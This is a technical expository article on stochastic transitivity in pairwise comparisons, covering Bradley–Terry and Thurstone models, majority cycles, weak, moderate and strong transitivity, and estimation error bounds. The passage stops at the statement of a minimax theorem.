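# Stochastic transitivity and models of intransitive pairwise comparisons

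## Comparison probabilities and the single-score assumption

Stochastic transitivity is a family of conditions on comparisons whose outcomes vary from one occasion to the next, such as chess games, votes, choices in a psychology experiment, or judgments about which of two chatbot answers is better. Ordinary transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The stochastic versions apply this rule to probabilities. Roughly, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should usually beat C.

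Statisticians usually rank items from pairwise comparisons by giving each item a single score and letting the difference between two scores determine the odds that one item beats the other. This assumes transitivity whatever the data look like. The assumption fails for rock, paper, scissors, because no three scores can put rock above scissors, scissors above paper and paper above rock.

### The comparison matrix and its two relatives

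For $n$ items, the comparison matrix $P$ has entries $P_{ij}$, the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$, where "beats" can mean winning a match or being preferred by a judge. If there are no ties, $P_{ij} + P_{ji} = 1$, so each pair of items needs only one probability, and the matrix has $n(n-1)/2$ free entries.

Two other tables hold the same information. The margin matrix has entries $A_{ij} = P_{ij} - 1/2$, the distance from an even contest. The log-odds matrix has entries $M_{ij} = \log(P_{ij}/P_{ji})$, with natural logarithms. Both are skew-symmetric, meaning that an entry changes sign when $i$ and $j$ trade places. (The letter A with subscripts always means a margin here; standing alone it is an item.)

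The best-known single-score model is Bradley–Terry, which Ernst Zermelo devised for chess in the 1920s and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. Each item has a score $s_i$, and the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are the difference in their scores, $M_{ij} = s_i - s_j$. Therefore $M_{AB} + M_{BC} = M_{AC}$, which means that the odds multiply. If A is a 2-to-1 favourite over B and B is a 3-to-1 favourite over C, then A must be a 6-to-1 favourite over C. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, show that this multiplication rule is enough to derive the model. They also show that the rule is equivalent to requiring, for any three items, that the results "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" are as probable as "A beats C, C beats B, B beats A".

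The psychologist Louis Thurstone had developed a closely related model by thinking about perception. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he supposed that the excellence an observer perceives in, say, a specimen of handwriting fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. In the simplest version, his Case V, the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for every specimen. Then $P_{ij} = \Phi((s_i - s_j)/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and the unit of the scale is that standard deviation. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits in practice.

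The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models are both additive models, which means that $P_{ij} = F(s_i - s_j)$ for some increasing function $F$ with $F(-t) = 1 - F(t)$. Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve for $F$, and Thurstone uses the normal cumulative distribution function. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so an additive model of $n$ items with a given $F$ has only $n-1$ free parameters. For 100 items, that is 99 parameters, compared with 4,950 if each pair had its own probability.

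Having so few free parameters is a large part of the model's appeal when data are scarce. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe its use in sport, voting and psychology, and more recently in the reward models that score responses when developers train language models on human feedback, and in ranking language models against one another. They trace the model's main weakness to the same small number of parameters. In general, 99 free parameters cannot reproduce a table with 4,950 independent entries.

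### Three items that form a cycle

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.80, B beats C with probability 0.55, and C beats A with probability 0.60.

| Comparison | Probability P | Log-odds M | Margin A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| B over C | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

This is a majority cycle, in which each item beats the next more than half the time and the last likewise beats the first. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two rows imply that the odds of A beating C are 4 × 1.22, a probability of about 83%. Thurstone's normal curve also gives 83%, but the true probability is 40%. Bradley–Terry requires the three log-odds in the table to sum to zero around the cycle, but they sum to 1.99.

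The error shrinks but does not disappear when the data include all three pairs. If each pair meets 100 times and the results match the probabilities exactly, A wins 80 times against B and 40 times against C, for a total of 120, while C wins 105 times and B wins 75. An item's Borda score is the sum of its probabilities of beating each of the other items. Dividing the win totals by 100 gives these scores: 1.20 for A, 1.05 for C and 0.75 for B.

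Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, picks the scores under which the observed results are most probable. For Bradley–Terry those are the scores at which every item's expected number of wins equals the number it actually won. Here that means

$$\hat P_{AB} + \hat P_{AC} = 1.20, \qquad \hat P_{BA} + \hat P_{BC} = 0.75,$$

with the hats marking fitted values, and the rule that log-odds add supplies the last equation. The solution, with scores centred on zero, is $s_A = 0.27$, $s_C = 0.07$ and $s_B = -0.34$. With these scores A beats B 65% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time and A beats C 55% of the time. The true figures are 80%, 45% and 40%, so the model names the wrong favourite in two pairs out of three. A million comparisons per pair would leave these numbers where they are, because the fault lies in the model and not in the sample.

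A small rearrangement of the results shows why. Reversing 15 of A's wins over B, 15 of B's wins over C and 15 of C's wins over A leaves the win totals unchanged, because each item loses 15 wins and gains 15. It also removes the cycle, since A now beats B 65 times in 100 and C 55 times in 100, and B still beats C more often than not. Yet the Bradley–Terry fit is the same for both sets of results, because with a fixed schedule it depends on the data only through the win totals. Hamilton and colleagues recount a 1963 derivation of the converse by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber, which shows that Bradley–Terry is the only model in which win totals carry all the information about strength.

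Win totals are still useful. In an additive model, an item with a higher score does at least as well against every opponent as an item with a lower one, so its Borda score cannot be lower. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) makes the same point for a broader class of models, in which ordering the items by Borda score recovers the model's underlying order. The cyclic example has no such order. The Borda ranking still puts A first because of its large margin over B, although A loses to C three times in five.

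Under a different standard, the best item is the Condorcet winner, which beats every other item more than half the time. The example has no such item. Even when one exists, it may not have the top Borda score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a case with 21 voters and four candidates in which candidate C wins all three of its head-to-head contests, including one against candidate B by 11 votes to 10. B beats another candidate 21 to 0 and finishes with 44 Borda points to C's 38. The dispute over whether the Condorcet winner or the Borda winner should win dates back to the eighteenth century.

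### Where cycles come from

The oldest source of intransitivity is disagreement within a group. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. Barnett's *The French Connection* translates Condorcet's first example, in which 60 voters prefer A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18, and C to A by 35 to 25. Condorcet kept head-to-head contests and proposed to settle such cases by setting aside the propositions with the least support.

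The running example could come from a population of this sort. Suppose eight of 20 voters rank the items A, B, C; eight rank them C, A, B; three rank them B, C, A; and one ranks them C, B, A. Then 16 of the 20 prefer A to B, 11 prefer B to C and 12 prefer C to A, which gives the probabilities 0.80, 0.55 and 0.60, even though no voter has a cyclic preference. Thurstone had seen that moving from one observer to many could cause trouble. He thought his normal curve was a safe assumption for a group as long as it was not "split in some curious way", but Condorcet's voters are split like this.

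One person's choices, pooled over time, can resemble those of a population whose members rank the options differently. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe an academic adviser who chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking is consistent on any given day and the seemingly irrational cycle appears only in the pooled record.

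If every choice comes from a mixture of consistent rankings, then $P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC} \le 1$, and likewise for every other ordering of three items. Regenwetter and colleagues call these the triangle inequalities. With five or fewer items, a mixture of strict rankings could have produced the table exactly when all of these inequalities hold. The running example satisfies them despite its majority cycle, with $0.80 + 0.55 - 0.40 = 0.95$. A second adviser in their story violates them. He chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but no mixture of consistent rankings can produce these figures, because any mixture that matched the first two would put A over C at least 80% of the time. The presence or absence of a majority cycle therefore does not establish whether everyone's preferences are transitive.

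The usual explanation for intransitivity within one person at one moment is that the person weighs several attributes. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory could not describe many real economic preferences, even approximately. The standard example comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that the test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer hires the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose three applicants score 120, 123 and 126, and those with lower scores have more experience. The first beats the second on experience, the second beats the third on experience, and the third beats the first on intelligence. These preferences form a cycle even though they belong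 to one person and don't change over time. Tversky reported finding this pattern in students' choices between gambles, but Regenwetter and colleagues dispute his evidence, partly because choices pooled over many sessions can form a cycle in the way the first adviser's did.

Games supply cycles with no preferences in them at all. A style of play that counters one opponent may be helpless against another, as in rock–paper–scissors. Dice can do it too. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, use a famous set of four, named after the statistician Bradley Efron:

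- A has the faces 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0.
- B has a 3 on every face.
- C has the faces 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2.
- D has the faces 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1.

Each die rolls higher than the next with probability 2/3, and D does the same to A. The dice fit Thurstone's general picture, in which each item has its own independent, fluctuating value and the higher value wins, but their fluctuations differ in shape. Makhijani and Ugander prove that when the noise is independent and identically distributed, the typical values put all the items in order and a majority cycle cannot arise. Normal noise also rules out a cycle, even when the widths differ, because the difference between two independent normal variables is symmetric around the gap in their means. A cycle requires lopsided distributions like those of the dice.

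How common cycles are outside such constructions is an empirical question. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) cites reports of cycles in animal dominance hierarchies, competitive games and human judgments.

### Two ways of dropping the score

An additive model assumes both that the items have a common order and that a formula turns positions on a scale into probabilities. We can keep the first assumption and drop the second. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) motivates this with a car buyer who always takes the more economical car when the gap in fuel economy is large and otherwise leans towards the more comfortable one. This is close to the rule of Tversky's employer, but here the two attributes rank the cars the same way, so no cycle arises. The probabilities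 still don't fit an additive model. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8 and car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, so the score gap between 1 and 2 would have to exceed the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both shows that the gap between 1 and 3 would have to exceed the gap between 2 and 4. But the buyer takes car 1 over car 3 with probability 7/8 and car 2 over car 4 every time. Work along this line replaces the formula with weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity, three increasingly strict conditions on how often A must beat C when A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C.

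The other way gives up the order too. One version uses the rank of the log-odds table, which is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. The rank is at most two under Bradley–Terry, and *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) allows a higher rank to accommodate intransitive results. Rank alone is not enough to distinguish ordered tables from cyclic ones, though, because every three-item log-odds table, including the one in the cyclic example, has rank two or zero. Without a common order, there may also be no best item. One substitute is the von Neumann winner, a lottery over the items that wins at least half the time on average against any single item.

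## Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Suppose that A beats B at least half the time and that B beats C at least half the time. Each of the three conditions then sets a floor under A's chance of beating C:

- weak stochastic transitivity (WST): $P_{AC} \ge 1/2$;
- moderate stochastic transitivity (MST): $P_{AC} \ge \min(P_{AB}, P_{BC})$;
- strong stochastic transitivity (SST): $P_{AC} \ge \max(P_{AB}, P_{BC})$.

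A comparison matrix satisfies a condition if the floor holds for every three items in every order. Davidson and Marschak (*Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, 1958) used the weak and strong versions as hypotheses about how students choose between small gambles. He and Natenzon (*Moderate Utility*, 2023) trace the moderate version to two economists of the same period, John Chipman and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen.

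If $P_{AB} = 0.6$ and $P_{BC} = 0.7$, the outcome depends on $P_{AC}$ as follows.

| $P_{AC}$ | WST | MST | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or below | fails | fails | fails |
| above 0.5 but below 0.6 | passes | fails | fails |
| from 0.6 to just under 0.7 | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.7 or more | passes | passes | passes |

If A beats C exactly half the time, WST fails when the items are taken in the order C, A, B. C beats A half the time and A beats B at least half the time, so WST requires C to beat B at least half the time, but C does so only 30% of the time.

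An additive model with a known curve $F$ determines $P_{AC}$ exactly. Bradley–Terry gives 0.778 here, and Thurstone's Case V gives 0.782. The running example, with probabilities 0.80, 0.55 and 0.40, fails even WST, as does every table with a majority cycle. If there are no ties, WST is equivalent to having no majority cycle.

Every additive model satisfies SST. Since $F(0) = 1/2$ and $F$ is increasing, the premise means that $s_A \ge s_B \ge s_C$. The difference $s_A - s_C$ is the sum of $s_A - s_B$ and $s_B - s_C$. Neither of these is negative, so their sum is at least as large as either one, and applying $F$ gives SST. SST implies MST because a maximum is never below a minimum. MST implies WST because both probabilities in the minimum are at least 1/2.

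None of the converse implications holds. In the table above, a $P_{AC}$ of 0.55 satisfies WST but not MST, and 0.65 satisfies MST but not SST. A table that satisfies SST but fits no additive model is harder to find. If $P_{AC}$ is 0.75, the scores 3, 2 and 0 produce gaps of 1, 2 and 3, and we can draw an increasing curve through 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75. A $P_{AC}$ of exactly 0.7 also satisfies SST, but then A and B have the same chance of beating C. Since A scores higher than B, a strictly increasing $F$ would have to give A the better chance. Davidson and Marschak overlook such ties when they argue that SST always suffices for three items.

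The noisy sorting model consists entirely of such ties, because the higher-ranked item wins with the same probability, say 2/3, however far apart the two items are in the ranking. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) points out that this model is a very special case of SST and that no additive model with a smooth $F$ can represent it. A counterexample that does not depend on ties needs at least four items, and the car buyer example from the previous section will provide one.

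SST has an equivalent form that is often easier to use, as Davidson and Marschak show: if $P_{AB} \ge 1/2$, then $P_{AC} \ge P_{BC}$ for every C. In other words, the favourite in a head-to-head contest does at least as well as the underdog against any third opponent. This form implies SST because $P_{AB} \ge 1/2$ gives $P_{AC} \ge P_{BC}$, and $P_{BC} \ge 1/2$ gives $P_{BA} \ge P_{CA}$, which is the same as $P_{AC} \ge P_{AB}$. The converse is immediate unless C beats both A and B more often than not. In that case, applying SST to the chain from C to A to B gives $P_{CB} \ge P_{CA}$, which is the same as $P_{AC} \ge P_{BC}$.

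Under SST, each item can still be given a single score. Tversky and J. Edward Russo proved in 1969 that a slightly stricter version, in which $P_{AC}$ must exceed both $P_{AB}$ and $P_{BC}$ whenever those two exceed 1/2, holds exactly when $P_{ij} = F(s_i, s_j)$ for a function $F$ that strictly increases in the first score and strictly decreases in the second. Ryan (2016), in *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*, shows that for a finite set of items, plain SST corresponds to the same formula with flat stretches allowed in $F$, as long as the scores still rank the items by which beats which. SST does not assume that only the difference between two scores matters, so a gap of one point may count for more at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

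### Dividing the score gap by a distance

SST is implausible when some pairs are much easier to compare than others. He and Natenzon recount an example from the statistician L. J. Savage, in which a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, the same as the first except for a few small improvements, such as a bell. The child would pick it over the plain bicycle at once but still hesitates between it and the pony. If the better bicycle beats the plain one nearly every time and the plain one beats the pony half the time, SST requires the better one to beat the pony nearly every time too, which contradicts the child's hesitation.

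In the moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, the score gap counts for less when the items are less alike:

$$P_{ij} = F\!\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{d_{ij}}\right).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is a distance metric, so it is symmetric and positive for distinct items, and it obeys the triangle inequality $d_{AC} \le d_{AB} + d_{BC}$. Two bicycles are close together, so a small difference in value largely determines which one is chosen, while the same difference has little effect on the choice between a bicycle and a pony, which are far apart.

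MST follows in one line. Write $r_{ij}$ for the ratio inside $F$, and suppose that $r_{AB}$ and $r_{BC}$ are both at least zero. Then

$$s_A - s_C = r_{AB}\,d_{AB} + r_{BC}\,d_{BC} \;\ge\; \min(r_{AB}, r_{BC})\,(d_{AB} + d_{BC}) \;\ge\; \min(r_{AB}, r_{BC})\,d_{AC},$$

where the last step is the triangle inequality. Dividing by $d_{AC}$ and applying $F$ gives $P_{AC} \ge \min(P_{AB}, P_{BC})$. The first inequality is strict when the two ratios differ, so the model excludes one borderline case that MST allows, in which $P_{AC}$ equals the smaller of two unequal probabilities (0.6, 0.7 and then 0.6). He and Natenzon build this exclusion into their definition of moderate transitivity. They then prove the converse as well: any table on a finite set of items that meets the stricter definition has a moderate utility representation. No finite amount of data could distinguish the two versions of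 the condition.

The triple from the start of the section illustrates the converse. Give A, B and C the scores 2, 1 and 0, and let $F(x) = 1/2 + x/2$. Then $P_{AB} = 0.6$ and $P_{BC} = 0.7$ require distances of 5 and 2.5. If $P_{AC} = 0.65$, the third distance is 6.67, which is less than the other two combined (7.5), so the triangle inequality holds. If $P_{AC} = 0.55$, the third distance would have to be 20, which violates the inequality, and changing the scores would not help. For larger sets, He and Natenzon use the items' ranks as scores and set a greater distance per point of score difference for pairs whose contests are closer to even. They also show that the triangle inequality is the only difference between MST and WST, because the formula covers exactly the tables that satisfy WST if $d_{ij}$ can be any positive symmetric number.

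Thurstone's model with correlated noise is a case of moderate utility. If the perceived values $X_i$ are jointly normal, then $X_i - X_j$ is normal too, and

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{E}[X_i] - \mathrm{E}[X_j]}{\mathrm{sd}(X_i - X_j)}\right).$$

The standard deviation of a difference obeys the triangle inequality, so it can serve as the distance. In Savage's example, suppose the plain bicycle and the pony both have a mean value of 0, the better bicycle has a mean of 0.2, and each has a standard deviation of 1. The child's values for the two bicycles have a correlation of 0.99, and the pony's value is independent of both. The child then chooses the better bicycle over the plain one 92% of the time, but over the pony only 56% of the time. This violates SST, which requires at least 92% in the second case, but satisfies MST, which requires at least 50%. In Case V, the noise is independent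 and has the same variance for every item, so all distances are equal and the model reduces to the additive model.

Tversky's elimination by aspects, which he published in 1972, leads to the same formula from a description of how people choose. Each option is a collection of aspects with different weights. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and discards every option that lacks it. With only two options, a shared aspect eliminates neither, so the choice depends on the others:

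$$P_{ij} = \frac{w(i \setminus j)}{w(i \setminus j) + w(j \setminus i)},$$

where $w(i \setminus j)$ is the total weight of the aspects that $i$ has and $j$ lacks. In He and Natenzon's translation, an item's score is the total weight of its aspects, the distance between two items is the total weight of the aspects that only one of them has, and $F(x)$ is again $1/2 + x/2$. The triangle inequality holds because any aspect that separates A from C must also separate B from one of them. MST therefore holds, but SST can fail. Suppose a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome each have aspects worth 10, with none in common, and that a small cash bonus adds an aspect worth 1 to the Paris trip. Paris with the bonus beats plain Paris every time, but it beats Rome with probability 11/21, or about 52%.

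Under moderate utility, a violation of SST also gives information about the distances. If $P_{AB} > P_{AC} > P_{BC} \ge 1/2$, then A must be closer to B than to C. He and Natenzon illustrate this with an experiment in which Tversky and Russo asked people which of two rectangles was larger. Rectangles B and C had equal areas, and people chose each half the time. Rectangle A, which was slightly larger, was chosen 85% of the time against B, the one that resembled it in shape, and 67% of the time against C.

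MST is still a substantial restriction. If three items have a fixed majority order and their three winning probabilities all differ, those probabilities can be ranked by size in six ways. WST allows all six rankings, MST allows four and SST allows two. With five items, MST allows fewer than one in 17 of the rankings that WST allows, and the fraction goes to zero as the number of items grows.

### Mixtures of rankings

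In a mixture of rankings, chance picks a complete ranking for each comparison, from a population of voters or from one person's changing moods, and the higher-ranked item wins. No single ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A. At most two of the three can hold at once, so averaging over the rankings gives

$$P_{AB} + P_{BC} + P_{CA} \le 2.$$

This triangle condition is the inequality from the previous section with $1 - P_{AC}$ replaced by $P_{CA}$. It shares only its name with the triangle inequality for distances. The condition also applies to the opposite cycle, and it allows majority cycles such as the running example. An equal split among Condorcet's three rankings gives three probabilities of 2/3, which sum to exactly 2.

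WST does not imply the triangle condition either. The second adviser's probabilities in the previous section satisfy WST but sum to 2.1 around the cycle. Si (2026) notes in *Is Complexity the Problem?* that one person could produce a similar pattern if A and C were very hard to compare.

MST, however, does imply the triangle condition. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then under MST $P_{AB} + P_{BC} - P_{AC}$ is at most the larger of the first two probabilities, and therefore at most 1. The opposite cycle also satisfies the condition, since two of its three probabilities are at most 1/2. Regenwetter and colleagues note that for up to five items, the triangle condition is sufficient for a mixture of rankings to exist that produces the table. Such a mixture could therefore produce any table of up to five items that satisfies MST.

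With six items this is no longer true. In a table that He and Natenzon adapt from earlier work, items 1 and 2 always beat item 3, item 2 always beats 5, item 1 always beats 6, and item 4 always beats both 5 and 6. The other nine contests can be as close to even as we like. The table satisfies MST. Now consider the events that item 3 ranks above 4, that item 5 ranks above 1, and that item 6 ranks above 2. No ranking consistent with the certain results can contain two of these events. For instance, if 3 is above 4, then 2 is above 6, because 2 is above 3 and 4 is above 6. In a mixture, the probabilities of the three events could therefore sum to at most 1, but in the table each is close to 1/2, so they sum to about 3/2.

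Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's models are mixtures of rankings, because in each the outcomes can be produced by drawing a random value for every item and having the item with the highest value win. Not every additive model is a mixture of rankings. Shah and colleagues construct a seven-item counterexample with a step-shaped $F$, under which two items are equally likely to win if their scores differ by at most 0.25, and the higher-scoring item always wins if the gap is larger.

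The overlap between these models makes it hard to tell from pooled data which one is at work. Si takes an example from an experiment on snacks, in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These figures satisfy MST and violate SST. Perhaps chocolate and fruit are hard to compare, as in the moderate utility model. But the same figures would arise if nobody hesitated at all and people simply had different tastes:

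| Ranking, best to worst | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

People may both differ in taste and hesitate. The pooled choices obey the triangle condition if each person's choices satisfy MST, because averaging preserves a linear inequality, but they may violate it if each person's choices satisfy only WST. For example, suppose two such people have values of $P_{AB}$, $P_{BC}$ and $P_{AC}$ of 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, 0.9, 0.1. Their averages are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.1, so the sum around the cycle, $P_{AB} + P_{BC} + P_{CA}$, is 2.2, which exceeds the condition's limit of 2.

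### The quadruple condition

Additive models have a consequence for four items that SST lacks. Suppose that A's chance against B is at least as good as C's chance against D, so that $s_A - s_B \ge s_C - s_D$. Adding $s_B - s_C$ to both sides gives $s_A - s_C \ge s_B - s_D$. In terms of probabilities,

$$P_{AB} \ge P_{CD} \quad\text{implies}\quad P_{AC} \ge P_{BD}.$$

This is the quadruple condition. When C and D are the same item, $P_{CD}$ is 1/2 and the condition reduces to the second form of SST. When A and C are the same item, it gives the converse, which is that if A does at least as well against B as against D, then D beats B at least half the time. For three items, the quadruple condition is therefore equivalent to Tversky and Russo's stricter version of SST, which rules out the tied example with 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7.

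The car buyer's choices satisfy SST but not the quadruple condition. Shah and colleagues give a full comparison matrix that agrees with those choices. Each entry below is the chance that the car in the row beats the car in the column.

| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
| Car 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 7/8 | 1 |
| Car 3 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| Car 4 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

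Each car does at least as well as the cars below it against every opponent, so SST holds. The quadruple condition fails because $P_{12} > P_{34}$ but $P_{13} < P_{24}$. Ordinary preferences could produce this matrix, for example if half of all buyers ranked the cars 1, 2, 3, 4; a quarter 2, 1, 4, 3; an eighth 3, 1, 2, 4; and an eighth 1, 2, 4, 3.

No choice of $F$ makes an additive model fit these probabilities. Any additive model must either make $P_{12}$ no greater than $P_{34}$ or make $P_{13}$ at least as great as $P_{24}$. In the true probabilities, $P_{12}$ exceeds $P_{34}$ by 1/8 and $P_{24}$ exceeds $P_{13}$ by 1/8, so at least one fitted probability is off by 1/16 or more. Shah and colleagues replace each car with a block of $n/4$ identical ones and show that the average squared error of the best additive fit stays above a positive constant however large $n$ becomes.

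The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1958 that the quadruple condition is also sufficient for an additive model if the items form a continuum. For example, if one item beats A 60% of the time and another beats it 80% of the time, then for every probability in between there must be an item that beats A with that probability. The probabilities must also vary continuously. Gambles for money come close to meeting these requirements, since the stakes can change by a cent at a time. Davidson and Marschak give a similar theorem with a different continuity assumption and note that in these continuous cases the scores are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

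On a finite set the quadruple condition is necessary but not sufficient for an additive model. The model can still be tested directly. Sorting the probabilities by size gives a list of inequalities between score gaps, and an additive model exists if some set of scores satisfies them all. He and Natenzon also state the complete condition, in a form due to the logician Dana Scott. Shuffling the $x$'s among themselves and the $y$'s among themselves in any list of contests "$x$ against $y$" gives a second list whose score gaps have the same total. So in an additive model, the $x$'s chances of winning in the first list cannot all be at least as high as those in the same places in the second, with at least one higher. If no probability is 0 or 1, any table that never breaks this rule fits an additive model.

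### Strong transitivity as an ordered matrix

Checking items three at a time is awkward when there are thousands of them, but conditions on the whole comparison matrix can replace those checks. Oliveira, Zehavi and Davidov express transitivity conditions globally in *Stochastic transitivity*, using comparison functions. For SST, statisticians usually work with the shape of the matrix. Shah and colleagues define an SST matrix as one whose items can be ordered so that, whenever $i$ comes before $j$, $P_{ik} \ge P_{jk}$ for every $k$. When the rows and columns follow that order, the entries never decrease from left to right along a row and never increase down a column. The car matrix is already in this form.

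No reordering works for the running example. Item A's row is 0.50, 0.80, 0.40 against opponents A, B and C, and item B's row is 0.20, 0.50, 0.55. A's entries are higher in the first two columns and lower in the third, so neither row can go above the other.

When no two items are evenly matched, the ordered-matrix definition and the definition by triples agree. Ties separate them. Suppose that $P_{AB} = 0.5$, $P_{AC} = 0.9$ and $P_{BC} = 0.6$. In the order A, B, C the matrix is

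$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.9 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0.6 \\ 0.1 & 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has the required shape. But B also beats A at least half the time, and A beats C 90% of the time, so by the triple definition B must beat C at least 90% of the time. It does so only 60% of the time. An even contest satisfies the premise in both directions, and the triple definition therefore forces evenly matched items to have identical records against everyone else. The matrix definition lets one of them be stronger.

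With a second tie, an ordered matrix can violate even WST. Suppose $P_{AB} = P_{BC} = 0.5$ and $P_{AC} = 0.9$. C beats B half the time and B beats A half the time, so WST requires C to beat A at least half the time, but C does so only 10% of the time. Ryan discusses the ordered-matrix property under the name "weak independence", which Peter Fishburn gave it in 1973, and notes that neither it nor WST implies the other. The statement by Shah and colleagues that their SST matrices all satisfy MST and WST therefore needs an exception for ties.

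The exception makes no difference to data analysis. Shifting every probability very slightly in favour of the item earlier in the order removes the ties and keeps the matrix ordered, and the two definitions then agree. The matrix form also makes estimation easier when the order is known, because SST is then a set of linear inequalities between neighbouring entries, and fitting a matrix to data under such inequalities is a standard problem. In most applications, however, the order is unknown, and $n$ items have $n!$ possible orders.

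## How well comparison probabilities can be estimated under strong transitivity

SST leaves open both the order of the items and the size of the probabilities, so it is not obvious that the condition rules out enough to help with estimation. Shah and colleagues studied the question in a simple setting. Each pair among $n$ items meets exactly once, and the results are independent. The results form a table $Y$, in which $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ won and 0 if it lost. The task is to estimate the whole comparison matrix from this one table. The error of an estimate $\hat P$ is the average squared error over all entries,

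$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left(\hat P_{ij}-P_{ij}\right)^2,$$

so an error of 0.01 means that the estimates are typically off by about 10 percentage points. A method's worst-case error over a class of matrices is its expected error on the matrix in that class that it handles worst. The minimax rate is the speed at which the lowest achievable worst-case error falls as $n$ grows.

With no assumptions about $P$, the average error does not fall as items are added. Chatterjee and Mukherjee (2016), in *Estimation in Tournaments and Graphs under Monotonicity Constraints*, point out that the number of unknown probabilities grows as fast as the number of results. For a single pair that meets once, the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected squared error gives the winner a probability of 3/4 and the loser 1/4. Its expected squared error is 1/16 whatever the true probability, so the average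 error stays near 1/16 however many items there are.

### Tables that no additive model fits

An additive model compensates for this shortage by pooling the $n-1$ results that bear on each item's score, but the model may be wrong. The block table from the previous section, which repeats each car in the car buyer's matrix $n/4$ times, satisfies SST but stays a constant distance from every additive model.

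The four-car argument also gives a lower bound on that distance. For any four cars, one from each block, two of the additive model's probabilities are off by a combined 1/8 or more, so their squared errors add up to at least 1/128. Averaging over all such choices gives a mean squared error of at least 1/1024 for the whole table, which is a root-mean-square error of about 3 percentage points per entry. This bound is small, but it does not shrink as the number of items grows.

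The floor applies to every non-decreasing curve $F$, including one chosen after seeing the data. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) proposes a model that learns $F$ from the data by alternating between fitting the scores for the current curve and fitting the best non-decreasing curve for the current scores. In experiments with football, baseball and tennis results, learning the curve could improve both predictions and rankings. But the model is still additive, so it cannot fit the block table either.

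Shah and colleagues also simulated results from the block table and fitted Thurstone's model by maximum likelihood. As $n$ grew, the error of the Thurstone fit levelled off above zero, while that of a general-purpose method for removing noise from matrices kept falling. In further simulations, the Thurstone fit did well on data from its own model and almost as well on Bradley–Terry data. It failed on random tables constrained only by SST, and on a noisy sorting table in which the higher-ranked item always won 90% of the time. The noisy sorting failure is due to the normal curve and is less serious for additive models in general, because an additive model with a curve that jumps almost like a step at zero would fit that table closely.

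The block table does not show how often real data resemble it. Ballinger and Wilcox's 1997 study of choices, which Shah and colleagues cite, rejected every additive curve it tried but usually did not reject SST. But the snack choices and Savage's bicycles in the previous section violate SST as well.

### The best possible error

The main theorem of Shah and colleagues puts the lowest achievable worst-case error over all SST matrices between two bounds:

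$$\frac{c}{n}\;\le\;\min_{\hat P}\,\max_{P\ \text{is SST}}\;\mathrm{E}[\text{error}]\;\le\;\frac{C\log^2 n}{n},$$

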